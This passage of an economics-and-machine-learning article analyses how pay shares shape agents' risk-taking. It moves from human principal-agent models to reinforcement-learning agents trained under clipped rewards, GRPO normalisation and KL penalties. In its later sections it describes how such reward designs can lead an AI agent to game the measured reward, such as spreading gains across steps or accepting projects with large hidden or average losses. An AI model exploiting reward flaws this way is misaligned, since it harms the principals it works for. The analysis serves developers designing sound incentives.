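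| Many CARA copies make correlated bets | A small share of the combined gain, or a larger share of each copy's own gain | Depends on whether the copies care about each other's pay |
| No share fits, pay has to be large, and the principal knows the agent's utility function and the largest possible gain | The inverse schedule, designed for the lowest plausible risk aversion | Can make the agent risk-seeking if the estimate is wrong |
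| The principal knows little about the agent except that it is risk-averse | A small proportional share that includes losses | The agent may be too cautious |

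## Allowing for hidden effort, adjustable stakes and deliberate gambling

The payments in the previous section are for an agent that works equally hard whatever its share and chooses among projects of a fixed size. Many agents can work less when the principal isn't watching, make a bet larger or smaller, or gamble with a result they have already achieved.

### The share that buys effort

Suppose an agent's effort e adds e dollars to the principal's gain on average, and luck adds a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The principal sees the gain but not the effort, and pays a fixed fee plus a share s of the gain. The effort costs the agent ½ce², so c measures how steeply the cost rises. The agent has a CARA utility function with absolute risk aversion r (the α of the earlier examples). When gains are normal, the usual formula for a CARA agent's risk premium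 is exact, so the agent's certainty equivalent is

fee + s × e − ½ce² − ½rs²σ²

One more dollar of output earns the agent s and costs it ce, so it works until e = s/c. Its risk aversion doesn't affect this choice, because effort doesn't change the risk.

The principal has to set the fee high enough for the agent to take the job, so it ends up paying for both the agent's effort and its discomfort with risk. A risk-neutral principal therefore chooses the share that maximises the total surplus:

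s/c − s²/(2c) − ½rs²σ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

This share comes from the model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987). If r = 0.01, c = 1 and σ = 10, the share is one half. The agent's effort then adds 50 cents to the gain, and the total surplus is 25 cents. With a 100% share, the effort would add the efficient $1, but the risk premium would reduce the surplus to zero. With a 0.05% share, the agent would bear almost no risk, but its effort would add only a twentieth of a cent.

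In this model, the efficient effort is always 1/c and the agent supplies s/c, so an agent with a 0.05% share supplies 0.05% of the efficient effort. That is a serious problem for a principal who has chosen a tiny share to make a CARA agent nearly risk-neutral.

How serious this is depends on the agent. Suppose a larger job in which the efficient effort would add $100,000, so c = 0.00001, and luck has a standard deviation of $500,000, the same as the running example's gamble. For an agent with r = 0.000001, the formula gives a share of 28.6%. Compared with a 0.05% share, this raises the value of the agent's effort from $50 to about $28,600. It also raises the agent's risk premium for the $1,000,000 gamble from $63 to about $35,600, measured in the principal's dollars. The agent would still choose the gamble over a safe $300,000, and would choose wrongly only if the safe project paid more than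 about $464,400. Most principals would accept that chance of a wrong choice in return for the extra effort.

For the agent in the running example, with r = 0.01, the formula gives a share of 0.004%. The agent takes the gamble at that share, but its effort adds just $4. Any share large enough to make this agent work much harder on such a risky job would require a prohibitive risk premium.

The conflict is worst if one share must cover two kinds of work. The same agent should get a half share on the small task, where results have a standard deviation of $10. If that half share also applied to the million-dollar project, the agent would value the gamble at about $139. A principal can avoid this by paying separately for routine work and large decisions, if it can measure their results separately. The formula is irrelevant to an agent that works just as hard for a flat fee, so the principal can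 choose that agent's share solely for its effect on risk.

In the model, the principal can offer only a fee and a share, but Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that no other contract would be better for the principal under their assumptions. Their agent can adjust its effort as results come in. Suppose it receives a bonus if annual sales reach $1,000,000. It can relax if it reaches the target in October, and it may give up if it has sold only $200,000 by then. A constant share pays the agent the same amount for each additional dollar of sales throughout the year. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute their result partly to the agent's many possible strategies, which let it exploit complicated payment schedules.

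### Evidence on risk and incentives

The formula predicts smaller shares in riskier businesses, but the real-world evidence for this is weak. The economist Canice Prendergast reviewed studies of the question in a survey published in 2002. Some studies of executive pay found the predicted pattern, but others, along with the studies of sharecropping and franchising, found no relationship or the opposite one.

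Araujo, Moreira and Tsuchida suggest in *The Trade-off Between Incentives and Endogenous Risk* that agents may be reducing the risk themselves. In the simplest version of their model, an agent with a share s of the gains and risk aversion r eliminates a fraction s²r/(1 + s²r) of the standard deviation. With a half share and an r of 2 in the model's units, that is one third. A researcher who measures the risk afterwards sees only the risk that remains, so a large share can go with either high or low observed risk. An agent with a large share may also spend much of its effort making results steadier. A risk-neutral principal benefits from steadier results only because it can pay a lower fee to an agent that faces less risk.

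Laboratory experiments can fix the risk in advance. In *Against the Odds!* (2023), Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues asked participants for the lowest fixed pay they would accept alongside different shares of an uncertain output. They found the predicted trade-off, even among participants who were risk-seeking overall. Earlier experiments had found small effects or none. In one, adding noise to output lowered the piece rate by only 8.1%. Corgnet and colleagues removed workplace complications such as social motives and hierarchies, so their result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much it matters in a real firm.

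### When the agent chooses the stake

A small share makes a CARA agent nearly risk-neutral about a gamble if the gamble's size is fixed, but not if the agent can choose it.

Suppose the agent can put any amount θ of the principal's money into an asset that earns 5% more than a safe investment on average, with a volatility (the standard deviation of its return) of 20%. The agent has a CARA coefficient of a and receives a share s of all gains and losses. With normally distributed returns, the stake adds

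0.05sθ − ½a × 0.04 × s²θ²

to its certainty equivalent. The best stake for the agent is

θ = 0.05/(0.04 × s × a) = 1.25/(s·a)

If the agent's share is halved, it doubles the stake, so its own exposure, s × θ, stays at 1.25/a. For the agent in the running example, that is $125.

| Share | Stake | Agent's own exposure | Principal's average gain | Standard deviation of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
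| 0.05% | $250,000 | $125 | $12,500 | $50,000 |
| 0.025% | $500,000 | $125 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.01% | $1,250,000 | $125 | $62,500 | $250,000 |
| 0.0005% | $25,000,000 | $125 | $1,250,000 | $5,000,000 |

At every share, the agent's risk premium is half of the average gain. If a principal cut the share from 0.05% to 0.0005% to make the agent less timid, the bet would become a hundred times larger, and the principal would have borrowed heavily to make it. A 4% fall in the asset would then wipe out a principal that had only $1,000,000.

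The matching share from the previous section still works. A CARA principal with a coefficient of 0.000001 would stake $1,250,000 on its own account, and an agent with a 0.01% share stakes the same amount. But mistakes in the share now do more harm. When the stake is adjustable, a share ten times too small makes the bet ten times too large, whereas with a fixed project it would only make the agent somewhat too willing to accept.

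By contrast, a CRRA agent that manages a fund for a share of its final value, and has no outside wealth, invests the same fraction of the fund in the risky asset whatever the size of its share. This is because the share doesn't affect how the agent ranks gambles. If it can trade continuously, that fraction is 1.25/γ, or 62.5% for γ = 2.

If the agent has outside wealth w₀, its share s matters again, because it invests as if it owned the whole fund plus w₀/s. With γ = 2, a $1,000,000 fund and $100 in safe savings, an agent with a 0.05% share invests $750,000 in the risky asset. Halving the share to 0.025% raises this to $875,000. The increase is much smaller than the CARA agent's because most of the CRRA agent's effective wealth is the fund.

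### Why a larger share may not buy more research

The CARA agent can resize its bets, which also undermines the share as an incentive to work. In *Portfolio delegation under short-selling constraints*, Gómez and Sharma (2003) give a short version of this irrelevance result, which they credit to Stoughton and to Admati and Pfleiderer.

A manager can study a risky asset before investing. The asset's return is normal with a mean of zero and a variance of one, in the model's units. Effort e buys a signal y equal to the return plus noise with variance 1/e, so more effort makes the signal more precise. After seeing y, the manager expects a return of ey/(1 + e), with a remaining variance of 1/(1 + e). As before, the best stake is the expected return divided by s·a times the variance:

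θ = e·y/(s·a)

The manager's own exposure is therefore e·y/a. It rises with effort and with the strength of the signal, but the share has dropped out. Averaging over all possible signals, the manager's expected utility doesn't depend on the share either. If V(e) is the cost of effort in the manager's utility function, the manager works until

V′(e) = 1/[2(1 + e)]

This condition does not depend on the share. If the principal doubles the share, the manager will halve the stake and do the same research as before.

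Suppose the manager's risk tolerance is 8 and the investor's is 24, in the model's units, and V(e) = ae². The manager chooses e = 1 at every share. If the investor could observe and dictate effort, the efficient level would be about 2.37. The manager ignores the investor's benefit from better research, and a share of the gain can't correct this. The share is then best used to divide the risk, so the investor should pay the matching share, 25%.

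Stoughton (1993), in *Moral Hazard and the Portfolio Management Problem*, found that linear contracts lead to a serious lack of effort, and that quadratic contracts can overcome it. Admati and Pfleiderer (1997), in *Does It All Add Up?*, found that when a manager's pay depends on the difference between their return and a benchmark's, the usual benchmarks don't help motivate effort and generally don't lead to the best portfolio for the investor. According to Stanford GSB, their findings suggest that these distortions can destroy 20% to 50% of the value of an active manager's information.

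The argument holds only if the manager has CARA utility, bears its share of losses as well as gains, and is free to borrow or sell short (sell borrowed assets to profit if their price falls). The principal must also be unable to control the portfolio. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* considers a principal who can see the manager's signal but not the effort behind it. The best fee in that case is a share of the fund plus a share of its return above a benchmark. The extra exposure can motivate research there because a principal who sees the signal can also tell which portfolio the manager ought to hold.

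Limits on borrowing and short-selling are a more common reason the result fails. Gómez and Sharma cite evidence that about 70% of mutual funds ban short-selling and over 90% ban buying with borrowed money. Suppose the stake can't exceed κ times the fund in either direction. The limit binds when the signal is stronger than κ·a·s/e. A manager with a small share wants large positions and so often hits the limit, at which point a stronger signal is worthless because the manager can't invest any more. With a larger share, the manager reaches its preferred exposure within the limit, can use more of what it learns, and so does more research.

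Under such limits, Gómez and Sharma prove that the matching share is no longer best when effort is hidden, and in all their numerical examples the best share is larger. When the manager's tolerance is 3, the investor's is 24 and the stake can't exceed the fund, the best share is more than 280% above the matching share of 11.1%. When both tolerances are 24 and the limit is ten times the fund, the best share is only 20% above the matching share of 50%. Even with the looser limit, an investor who used the matching share could lose up to 9% in certainty-equivalent terms. They also find that quadratic contracts, which solve Stoughton's problem, beat linear ones under these limits only for some parameter values.

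Likewise, in the running example, the agent seeks $125 of exposure, so if the principal limits the stake to $1,000,000, an agent with any share below 0.0125% will stake the full amount. The limit lets the principal control the size of the bet directly and choose the share to encourage effort. Limiting the stake is safer than relying on a small share to restrain an agent that can borrow.

### Gambling with the result

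An agent can also take risks that bring the principal no extra return. A chief executive who expects to miss an earnings target might cut maintenance, which makes a good quarter more likely but occasionally causes a disaster. Barron and colleagues model an agent that chooses its effort, sees an intermediate output x, and can then replace x, for free, with any gamble whose average is x. The principal sees only the final output and bases the agent's pay on it.

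Let v(y) be the agent's utility from the payment for a final output of y. The best the agent can do with an intermediate output of x is the highest value of

(1 − p) × v(y₁) + p × v(y₂), where (1 − p) × y₁ + p × y₂ = x

These values, plotted against x, form the concave closure of v, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above v. Wherever v is below this curve, the agent gambles between the nearest points on either side where the two meet.

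Suppose a risk-neutral agent receives a $1,000 bonus if output reaches $100,000 and nothing otherwise, and output can't fall below zero. If output is at $60,000 and the agent stops there, it earns nothing. If it instead takes a gamble with a 60% chance of $100,000 and a 40% chance of zero, its expected bonus is $600. The concave closure of this pay scheme rises in a straight line from zero to $1,000 as output rises from zero to $100,000, then stays flat. So the agent's expected pay is the same as if it had a 1% share of output up to $100,000.

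The principal could offer that 1% share with the same cap from the start. The agent would have no reason to gamble, but would earn the same on average and work just as hard. More generally, Barron and colleagues prove that for any contract that leads to gambling, some contract that makes the agent's utility concave in output is at least as good for the principal, and strictly better if either party is risk-averse.

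They also show that a linear contract is optimal for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. If the agent couldn't gamble, the principal would like to pay only for the highest outputs, which are the best evidence of hard work. The possibility of gambling rules out such convex contracts. A strictly concave contract pays too much for low output and too little for high output. The principal can replace it with a linear contract that gives the agent the same expected utility, gets more effort and leaves the principal with less risk. The result holds whether the principal is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving.

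The straight line can be expensive, because the payment has to be at least zero at the worst output the agent can produce. If the agent in the bonus example could lose up to $900,000, it could turn its $60,000 into a 96% chance of $100,000 and a 4% chance of losing $900,000. To remove the temptation with a 1% share, the principal would have to measure the share from −$900,000, and an output of $60,000 would earn the agent $9,600 instead of $600. As the worst possible loss grows, the cost of motivating the agent without provoking a gamble rises without limit, and the effort the principal should ask for falls towards zero. Where possible, it is cheaper to prevent the agent from taking positions that could lose that much.

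### Gambling by risk-averse agents

A risk-averse agent needs a stronger incentive to gamble than a risk-neutral one. It never adds pointless noise when it receives a proportional share of gains and losses. It starts to do so only when the payment is more convex than the inverse schedule that would make it risk-neutral.

Barron and colleagues find that when the agent is risk-averse and the principal is risk-neutral, the best contract often has two parts. At low outputs the agent's utility rises in a straight line, and at high outputs it rises more and more slowly. The second part saves the principal money, because raising the agent's utility costs more as the agent gets richer. In the running example, raising it by 0.001 units costs 10 cents when the agent has nothing but $5.61 when it has $400.

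This contract is the best way to get effort from an agent that can only add risk. In the running example, the problem is instead that a cautious agent can turn down a good gamble for a smaller but safer gain. A contract that leaves the agent risk-averse at high outputs would not prevent that.

The assumption that gambling costs the agent nothing is also extreme. If the agent's cost rises with the variance it adds, the best contract for a risk-neutral agent is slightly convex, and it approaches a straight line as that cost falls. Barron and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies to agents that move output from one period to another. Suppose a salesperson earns a bonus for selling $100,000 in a month, and has $60,000 of sales in each of two months. Delaying $40,000 of the first month's sales until the second earns the salesperson one bonus instead of none. A salesperson paid a constant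 share of sales would gain nothing from the delay.

### Linear contracts when the principal doesn't know the options

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) models a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by the worst result it could produce, whatever other actions the agent might have. Both parties are risk-neutral, and the agent has limited liability.

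Suppose the principal knows only that the agent can take the running example's gamble, at no cost to itself. With a 0.05% share, the gamble would earn the agent $250 on average. The agent might have other options, but it will choose one only if it expects to earn at least that much. The principal keeps $1,999 for every dollar the agent receives, so it can count on at least $499,750 on average. If the principal caps the payment at $250, the gamble pays the agent only $125 on average. The agent would then prefer a project with a sure gain of just over $250,000, so the average amount the principal can count on falls by half.

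Carroll proves that no single contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. He starts with any contract and finds the worst case for the principal among the actions that the agent might accept. Some straight line through that point lies on or above the contract everywhere. If the principal offers the line instead, the agent is at least as well off, and the fixed relation between the two parties' payoffs guarantees the principal at least as much as before. The principal can then drop any fixed fee and keep the difference.

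The theory also gives the best share, which is √(c/E) when the known action costs the agent c and yields an average gain of E. Suppose the gamble requires $100 worth of effort. With a 0.05% share, the agent nets only $150, and the guarantee falls to about $299,900. The best share is about 1.4%, which raises the guarantee to about $486,000. At 0.02% or below, the agent has nothing to gain from the gamble, and the principal has no guarantee. A very small share is therefore fragile even with a risk-neutral agent, since the agent may prefer almost any easier alternative.

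Carroll's argument depends on limited liability, because without it the principal could sell the whole project to the agent for a fixed price. The argument also fails if the agent could gain a great deal from harmful actions, such as stealing the output. If the parties are risk-averse and their utility functions are known, the best contract is linear in utility instead of dollars, so the payment schedule for a risk-averse agent may have to be curved.

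Carroll's agent may be able to reduce risk as well as add it, so a concave contract is vulnerable too. The agent in Barron and colleagues' model can't reduce risk, so a concave contract can sometimes be best there. *Managerial Incentives* (Diamond, 1995) reaches a similar conclusion to Carroll's without assuming the worst case. If the agent can choose from a complete set of fair gambles and insurance, a proportional payment costs no more than any other schedule that induces effort.

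More recent work weakens the case for a single share but supports linear contracts. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) considers a principal who draws a contract at random and shows it to the agent before the agent acts. This can raise the principal's guaranteed payoff by an arbitrarily large factor, and every contract in the draw can still be linear. Randomizing helps only if the options the principal doesn't know about are the same whichever contract is drawn.

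Carroll warns against using his result to justify linear contracts in models where the principal knows all of the agent's options. The best linear share is generally different in that case, and a nonlinear contract may do better.

### When the measured gain isn't the real one

All of these results assume that the principal bases pay on its true gain, but many contracts base pay on something easier to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, which the tests don't measure. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

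In the 1991 model, the agent divides its attention among several tasks, and how burdensome it finds the work depends on the total attention it gives. Paying for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the less the principal should pay for the one it can measure. If the agent will do some work without a bonus, a fixed wage can be the best contract, even when some tasks can be measured well and the agent would respond strongly to bonuses for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why a newspaper may pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a salary.

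This problem doesn't depend on the agent's risk aversion. A risk-neutral agent paid any share of measured profit maximises average measured profit.

A bad measure can also reward a risk-averse agent for taking the wrong risks. Suppose the agent in the running example has a third option that is certain to add $400,000 to this year's profit but carries a 10% chance of losing $5,000,000 after the agent has been paid. On average, the principal loses $100,000. With a 0.05% share, the agent values the $1,000,000 gamble at about $69 and would get $150 from the safe $300,000 project and $200 from the third option, so it chooses the option with the hidden loss.

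With a 0.0005% share, the agent takes the gamble, because it values the gamble at about $2.47 and the project with the hidden loss pays it only $2. The larger share makes the agent more averse to risk in measured profit, and so more willing to accept risk that the measure leaves out. A principal who looked only at the accounts would see a cautious agent with steady results. If the gamble weren't available, the agent would choose the project with the hidden loss over the safe $300,000 even at the smaller share, as would any agent that prefers more money to less.

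The obvious remedy is to measure the gain over a longer period, so that the loss arrives before the agent is paid. If that isn't possible, Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests restricting what the agent may do, which can replace incentives when performance is hard to measure. For example, the principal could forbid the agent to sell insurance against rare disasters, or cap the loss any project could cause. It could also divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to an agent paid a large share of the gains and the rest to one paid a fixed wage.

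## Rewarding a reinforcement-learning agent with a share of the gains

The principals in the earlier sections had to take the agent's utility function as given. A developer who trains an AI agent has more control, because training shapes how the agent ranks gambles. In reinforcement learning, the agent uses a rule called a policy to choose actions in an environment, such as a game, a simulated market or a set of coding tasks. The agent receives a reward after each action, and the rewards from one attempt add up to its return. Training makes the actions that led to high returns more likely.

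### Expected return and the size of the share

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise

J = E[Σ δᵗ × Rₜ]

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and δ, a discount factor between zero and one, gives later rewards less weight. The objective depends on the average return and ignores its spread. As Koenig (2012) explains in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, maximising the expected total reward amounts to having a linear utility function, which makes the agent risk-neutral.

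If the developer sets the reward equal to the principal's gain, the agent in the running example learns to take the gamble, because $500,000 on average is more than a safe $300,000. If the reward is a share s of the gain, J is multiplied by s for every policy, so the best policy is the same whether the share is 0.0005% or 50%. The share can affect how fast the agent learns. In the simplest algorithms, each adjustment to the policy is proportional to the reward, so halving the share is like halving the step size.

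This suits a risk-neutral principal, since the share doesn't have to be tiny, but it is a problem for a risk-averse one. The CARA principal with a coefficient of 0.000001 values the gamble at about $379,900 and would rather have a safe $400,000, but an agent trained on any positive share takes the gamble. The matching share, a_P/(a_A + a_P), doesn't help, because the agent's coefficient a_A is zero and the formula gives a share of 100%, which leaves the principal with neither risk nor gain.

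The result holds only if the gain is the sole term in the reward. If the developer also subtracts a penalty for computing time, a smaller share reduces the weight of the gain relative to the penalty, and the agent learns to do less work.

### Training reward and the system's own preferences

An agent trained this way is risk-neutral in its training reward, but that reward is a score, not money. If someone later pays the agent money equal to 0.05% of the gain, the agent may ignore it or have a use for it that makes the first $150 worth far more than the next $350.

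Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, note that carefully designed payments can align human workers with a goal, but that how AI agents respond to incentives is less clear and depends on their training. They add that a developer can program an AI agent's "utility" or have the agent learn it. A principal who controls the training can therefore choose the objective directly, while one who hires a finished system has to find out what it values, if anything, before paying it.

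### Clipped rewards

Some common training choices make the share matter again, or stop the agent from being risk-neutral. One is to clip the reward, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. DeepMind clipped rewards at 1 and −1 for its 2015 Atari-playing agent, because scores varied greatly from game to game.

Clipping the reward limits how much a large gain or loss can affect it. Suppose the reward is 0.05% of the gain or loss, clipped at 100 and −100, so that any amount beyond $200,000 makes no difference. A safe gain of $300,000 then scores 100, while a gamble between a larger gain and nothing scores 100 or 0, so the agent learns to play safe. But clipping also makes the agent reckless about large losses. A project with a 90% chance of gaining $200,000 and a 10% chance of losing $5,000,000 loses $320,000 on average, but its average score is 80, so the agent prefers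 it to doing nothing.

With a 0.0005% share and the same limits, none of these rewards reaches a limit, so the agent takes the gamble and turns down the losing project, as a risk-neutral agent should. Under clipping, a smaller share therefore brings the agent closer to risk neutrality by keeping its rewards within the limits, not by changing the effect of a curved utility function.

Clipping usually applies to each step, so it also distorts the timing of gains and losses. With the 0.05% share, a $1,000,000 gain in a single step scores 100, but the same gain spread evenly over five steps scores 500. The agent therefore learns to spread its gains over many steps and take its losses in one.

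### Group normalisation

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes G attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The result is the attempt's advantage. The algorithm makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every reward is multiplied by s, both the top and the bottom of the fraction are multiplied by s, so the share cancels exactly. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails if the share makes the rewards tiny too.)

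Normalisation also limits how bad a disaster can look. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and their squares add up to G. If one attempt has an advantage of A₁, the other G − 1 must add up to −A₁, and their squares add up to at least A₁²/(G − 1). Therefore

A₁² + A₁²/(G − 1) ≤ G

which simplifies to |A₁| ≤ √(G − 1). *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) states the same bound. For a group of eight it is about 2.65. Some implementations calculate the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of G, and *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that a lone outlier among eight otherwise equal rewards then gets 2.47, whatever the size of the gap.

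Suppose seven attempts gain $200,000, $250,000, $300,000, $300,000, $300,000, $350,000 and $400,000. The table shows how the advantages depend on the eighth.

| Result of the eighth attempt | Its advantage | Advantage of the $400,000 attempt | Advantage of the $200,000 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains nothing | −2.31 | 1.21 | −0.55 |
| Loses $500,000 | −2.59 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Loses $50,000,000 | −2.65 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

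Making the loss a hundred times larger increases its weight by only about 2%. The larger loss also hides the differences among the other attempts, so in the bottom row the model barely learns to prefer $400,000 to $200,000.

This can train an agent to accept projects that lose a lot of money on average. Suppose a project gains $100,000 with 99% probability and loses $50,000,000 otherwise, for an average loss of $401,000. In a group of eight attempts, four take the project and four do nothing. In 96% of such groups there is no disaster, and each attempt that took the project gets an advantage of 1, for a total of 4. If one of those four attempts ends in disaster, it gets −2.65 and the other three get 0.38 each, for a total of about −1.5. On average, training therefore pushes the agent towards the project. In evenly split groups, this holds until the chance of disaster reaches about 25%, however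 large the loss. A risk-neutral agent would refuse this project if the chance of disaster were above 0.2%.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that when a group has just two attempts, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The gamble in the running example beats the safe $300,000 half the time, so training in pairs would leave the agent indifferent between the gamble and the safe option, even if the prize were $1 billion. Larger groups reduce the problem because their standard deviations vary less from group to group, and dividing by a constant affects only the step size. But for a disaster that happens once in a thousand attempts, a group would have to contain many thousands of attempts.

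Across tasks, normalisation similarly gives every group whose rewards vary the same total weight, so a decision about $100 influences the agent as much as one about $1,000,000.

A developer also cannot rely on a small share to keep the gain a minor influence on training when it is added to a larger reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied language-model agents trained with a main reward for completing the task and a small extra reward for predictions. In groups where every attempt failed, the extra reward could supply nearly all the variation, which normalisation then scaled up to full size regardless of the extra reward's coefficient. If the main reward is for finishing a report and the extra reward is 0.05% of the principal's gain, the gain can dominate training whenever all the attempts in a group finish the report, or none do.

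The simplest fix is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved both the quality and the diversity of a model's answers when the rewards were detailed but noisy, and made little difference on mathematics problems scored right or wrong. Neither test involved money, but the change keeps the size of the differences between rewards, which a risk-neutral principal needs. The developer can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of tasks, which gives more weight to groups with more at stake.

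### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Language-model developers often penalise the model for moving too far from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. With a share s, the objective becomes

E[sx] − η × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the reference, η sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' probabilities differ. The best policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to

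π₀(option) × e^(s × average gain / η)

The size of the share therefore affects the agent's choices again. Suppose the reference policy takes the gamble 10% of the time, and η is 50. With a 0.0005% share, the gamble's average reward is 1 more than the safe project's, and the best policy gambles 10.2% of the time. With a 0.05% share, the difference is 100, and the best policy gambles 45% of the time. With a 5% share, it almost always gambles.

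The penalised agent responds only to average gains. With a small share it keeps its old behaviour, which could be cautious or risky, so it is not simply the reverse of the CARA agent, which gambles when its share is small. The size of the share has no such effect in the original form of GRPO, which normalises the rewards before applying the penalty.

### Agents that stop when their budget runs out

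An agent with a risk-neutral objective can also act cautiously or recklessly if its task can end early. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study this in a survival bandit. At each step the agent picks an action, and the reward R is added to its budget b. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. It can't lose more than it has, so the reward it actually receives is max(−b, R).

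The agent maximises its expected total of these rewards. The floor on losses encourages it to take risks, while the prospect of future rewards encourages caution, because the agent earns nothing after it stops. With a big enough budget, neither effect matters, and the agent picks the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget, it favours survival over immediate reward when many steps remain, but gambles near the end.

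Their main example is an AI assistant talking to an impatient user. Satisfying the user is worth 10, a neutral reaction 1, dissatisfaction −20 and strong dissatisfaction −100. The budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the conversation ends if it runs out.

| Answer | Possible outcomes | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
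| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average, but the assistant gives the extremely detailed one when it has one round left and a budget of 10. If the budget is small and the conversation could last long, the assistant asks for more detail until it has built up some goodwill.

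Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a coin game on five language models, as an informal check and not a statistical test. With $1 and three rounds to play, the three reasoning models chose a coin flip for $10 over a sure $1 when told to think at length. This is the best strategy because they could lose only their $1. When told to think briefly, they took the sure dollar, as the other two models did.

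Penalising the bad outcome more heavily doesn't help when the agent already stands to lose its whole budget. With a budget of 10, a penalty of 1,000 for strong dissatisfaction has the same effect as a penalty of 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead propose rewarding the outcomes of a safer action. In the example, the developer could raise the reward for a neutral reaction until the assistant prefers to ask for more detail. This is guaranteed to work only if the safe and risky actions have no outcomes in common. The moderate and extreme answers can both satisfy the user, so a larger reward for satisfaction would make both more attractive.

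They also propose making the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more to lose by stopping. The number of extra steps needed is roughly the value of continuing divided by how much the safe action raises the probability of survival. If that increase is small, the agent may have to plan very far ahead, and the longer horizon can also make it too cautious.

A developer who trains the agent in simulation can more easily subtract the full loss, even when the attempt ends, because the reward there is only a score. If an agent does run on its own budget, giving it a smaller share of losses makes the budget less likely to run out and distort the agent's choices.

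### Training the agent to be risk-averse

A risk-averse principal can put its own utility function into the reward. This is the inverse payment schedule in its easiest form, because the agent is risk-neutral in reward and there is no curve to offset. The developer gives a single reward at the end of each attempt:

reward = U(W + x)

where W is the principal's other wealth. For the CARA principal, U(x) = 1 − e^(−0.000001x). The gamble then scores 0.316 on average, a safe $300,000 scores 0.259 and a safe $400,000 scores 0.330, so the agent takes the gamble over the $300,000 but not over the $400,000.

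It would be wrong to apply U to each step's gain separately. Ten gains of $100,000 would score 0.95 in total, while one gain of $1,000,000 would score 0.63. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no reward based only on the current state and action can express the standard risk-averse utility functions of the total, including the CARA and CRRA families. If Xₜ is the total gain so far, the developer can instead use

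Rₜ = U(W + Xₜ) − U(W + Xₜ₋₁)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to U of the final total minus U(W). The agent has to see the running total, which gives it more situations to learn about. A single reward at the end avoids calculating one at each step, but makes it harder to identify which actions helped. Either way, the curve is nearly flat for large gains. A gain of $5 million scores 0.993 and one of $10 million scores 0.99995, so the agent learns little from the difference. Clipping the reward or normalising it within groups would distort the principal's curve again.

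A CARA principal can also leave the reward in dollars and change the objective to the certainty equivalent:

−(1/a) × ln E[e^(−aX)]

where X is the total gain and a is the principal's coefficient, 0.000001 in the example. This ranks policies exactly as the CARA reward does. Past gains multiply every option's term by the same factor, so the agent doesn't need to remember them. But if the developer trains on a share of the gain, sX, the agent's coefficient towards the principal's dollars becomes s × a, as it would for a CARA agent that was paid the share. With a 0.05% share, the developer has to set a to 0.002 to produce the coefficient the principal wants.

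This objective makes training unstable. Each attempt has a weight of e^(−aX). With a = 0.000001, an attempt that loses $10 million counts about 22,000 times as much as one that breaks even, and one that loses $20 million counts about 485 million times as much, so a few rare attempts can determine the whole update. The average weight may also be infinite. Suppose a failing project loses $1 million each month and has an even chance of ending after each one. It loses $2 million on average, but its certainty equivalent with the same a is minus infinity. Koenig's paper examines when such expected utilities are finite.

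Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids exponential weights. It is the average result in the worst fraction q of cases, and it can be calculated as

CVaR = the maximum over t of { t − (1/q) × E[max(t − X, 0)] }

With q = 0.8, the worst 80% of cases in the running example's gamble are the 50% in which it pays nothing and another 30% in which it pays $1,000,000. They average $375,000, close to the CARA principal's $379,900. With q = 0.5 or less, the gamble is worth nothing to the agent, which would prefer a sure $1. Multiplying every gain by s multiplies the CVaR by s, so the share doesn't affect the agent's choices.

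*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an existing method that trains language models on the worst fraction of their responses in this way. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. If q is 5%, the developer needs about 2,000 attempts to get 100 from the bad tail, and even those may not include a disaster that happens once in 10,000 attempts. The agent also gets no credit for improving results outside the tail, so CVaR may be a poor match for a principal who cares about large gains as well as large losses.

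Risk-averse objectives can have other uses in training. *RiskPO* (2025) reports that a risk-averse objective kept language models from becoming overconfident too early and improved their reasoning. This is evidence that developers can train large models on such objectives, but not that the resulting models turn down risky projects.

### Agents that learn under linear contracts

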